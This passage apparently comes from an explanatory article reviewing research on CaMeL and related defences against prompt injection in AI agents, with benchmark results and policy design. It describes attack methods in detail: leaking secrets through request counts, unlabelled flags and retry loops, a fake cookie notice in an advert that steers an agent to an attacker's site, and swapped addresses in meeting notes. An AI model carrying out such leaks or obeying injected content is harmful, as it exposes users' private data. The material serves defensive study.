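With GPT-5.2, Randori solved the task in 36 of the 48 runs without an attack, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planning model had approved the use of the file, so the check passed. Without the planning model's power to make exceptions, Randori blocked this attack too, but it solved the task in five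 or six fewer runs with each of the two models tested that way.

Planning ahead is hardest when the agent has to react to what appears on a screen. Foerster and colleagues gave a CaMeL version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 109 tasks that the ordinary agent had solved. The program for a typical task needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches to allow for events such as unexpected pop-ups. The CaMeL version solved 28% of the tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

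The researchers report the second figure as the share of performance the agent kept. But a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts worked, so somebody would have to recognise the successful one. That may be easy when the task is to change a font, but when the task is to send an email, the failed attempts may already have sent the wrong message.

### Policies and approvals

Somebody has to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. They recommend keeping shared rules in one place, in a language designed for access policies. This reduces the work but doesn't help when the same action can have different effects. A click at one screen position may log the user in on one page and delete their data on another, so Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their version of CaMeL.

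CaMeL also checks each tool call separately, which makes some rules hard to express. A security team might require its assistant to close or escalate every incident ticket it opens. No single tool call breaks that rule, because the failure is a missing call, like those that safety engineers look for with STPA. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program against such rules before the interpreter runs any of it. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model a sequence of steps that breaks it and asks for a corrected version. It may reject some safe programs, because it simplifies loops to keep the number of cases finite.

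When a policy blocks a tool call, the application can ask the user to approve it. To keep users from approving requests blindly, Tallam and Miller propose letting the assistant read ordinary data without asking, requiring a quick confirmation for changes to the user's own files, and reserving the strictest approval for payments and outside email. They do not report testing this scheme on CaMeL.

Fewer approval requests may make users more careful, but even a careful user can approve a harmful email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could get the model to hide private data in characters that don't appear on screen. Code can help by displaying or removing these characters before the user sees the email.

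### Leaks that the labels miss

An application can reveal a secret without sending it, through an indirect route called a side channel. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that holds a secret number and requests a web page that many times. Each request looks harmless, but anyone who can read the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests.

Garby and colleagues found another way to leak data, which exploits how CaMeL assigns labels. In a simplified version, a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that clears the flag never runs, so the interpreter never marks the flag as secret. The program then sends an email if the flag is still set. Because none of the values the policy checks are marked secret, the email is allowed, and its recipient learns that the customer is rich.

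CaMeL also lets the planning model try again if a program fails. Whether a policy blocks the program may depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question about that secret. The interpreter does not track the retry loop, so an attacker who controlled repeated attempts could learn the whole secret one answer at a time.

These leaks are less serious than they appear because the planning model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. A supplier who can only edit the meeting notes can't make the model write a program with a suspicious flag in it. The risk is greater if he can also influence the request. Garby and colleagues address the flag and retry problems with a new programming language, LLMbda, and a computer-checked proof that secrets don't affect public outputs. The proof doesn't rule out a small leak from whether a program finishes,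 and it holds only if the labels are correct.

### Results outside the original benchmark

Several later tests compared controls of this kind with other defences. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes an April 2026 test in which an automated attacker kept changing its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code inspected answers before the user saw them and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

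*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which controls tool calls from outside the model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better than the standard one. The evaluation included only one hand-written adaptive attack, so others might work better.

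CaMeL's advantage is less clear in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). On newly written attacks, the success rate was 17.5% without a defence, 7.5% with the PromptArmor filter and 2.5% with CaMeL. But the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 27.5% with CaMeL. The attack rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, CaMeL stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor, too few to establish which is safer.

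*INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable reduction in attacks from a "CaMeL-style" control on agents that work through the command line. The result covers only the researchers' own adaptation, but a company that builds something similar to CaMeL can't assume it has CaMeL's guarantees. A single command-line tool can read, delete and send files, so a program that may call it has almost as much freedom as an ordinary agent.

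These scores come from benchmarks, so a company considering CaMeL would have to measure how many of its own employees' requests the policies block. Tallam and Miller described CaMeL in 2025 as a prototype that needed more work before production use.

### False content and wrong plans

An attacker who can't add a step can still give the agent false information. Foerster and colleagues call one form of this branch steering. Programs for web browsing usually include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The reading model reported the notice's position, the interpreter clicked on it as the planning model's program specified, and the browser opened the attacker's website.

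The researchers tried to catch such lies by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by having other models check the answer. Versions of their attacks got past both checks. Stricter checks also rejected more genuine content.

The same problem affects the contract email. The supplier can't get the contract sent to himself, but he could replace the manager's address in the notes with another facilities team member's. The policy would allow the email because that person has permission to read the contract. To prevent this, the company could take addresses from its staff directory, which the supplier can't edit.

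A program can also be wrong when all the data are true. Suppose the contracts folder contains this year's cleaning contract and last year's, and the planning model writes a program that sends the older one. The interpreter sends it because the request was genuine, the recipient is allowed to read both files, and nobody attacked the assistant.

The planning model may write the right program 99 times and the wrong one the hundredth time. Because CaMeL produces the whole program before running it, a team can collect hundreds of programs for the same request and check them without running any.
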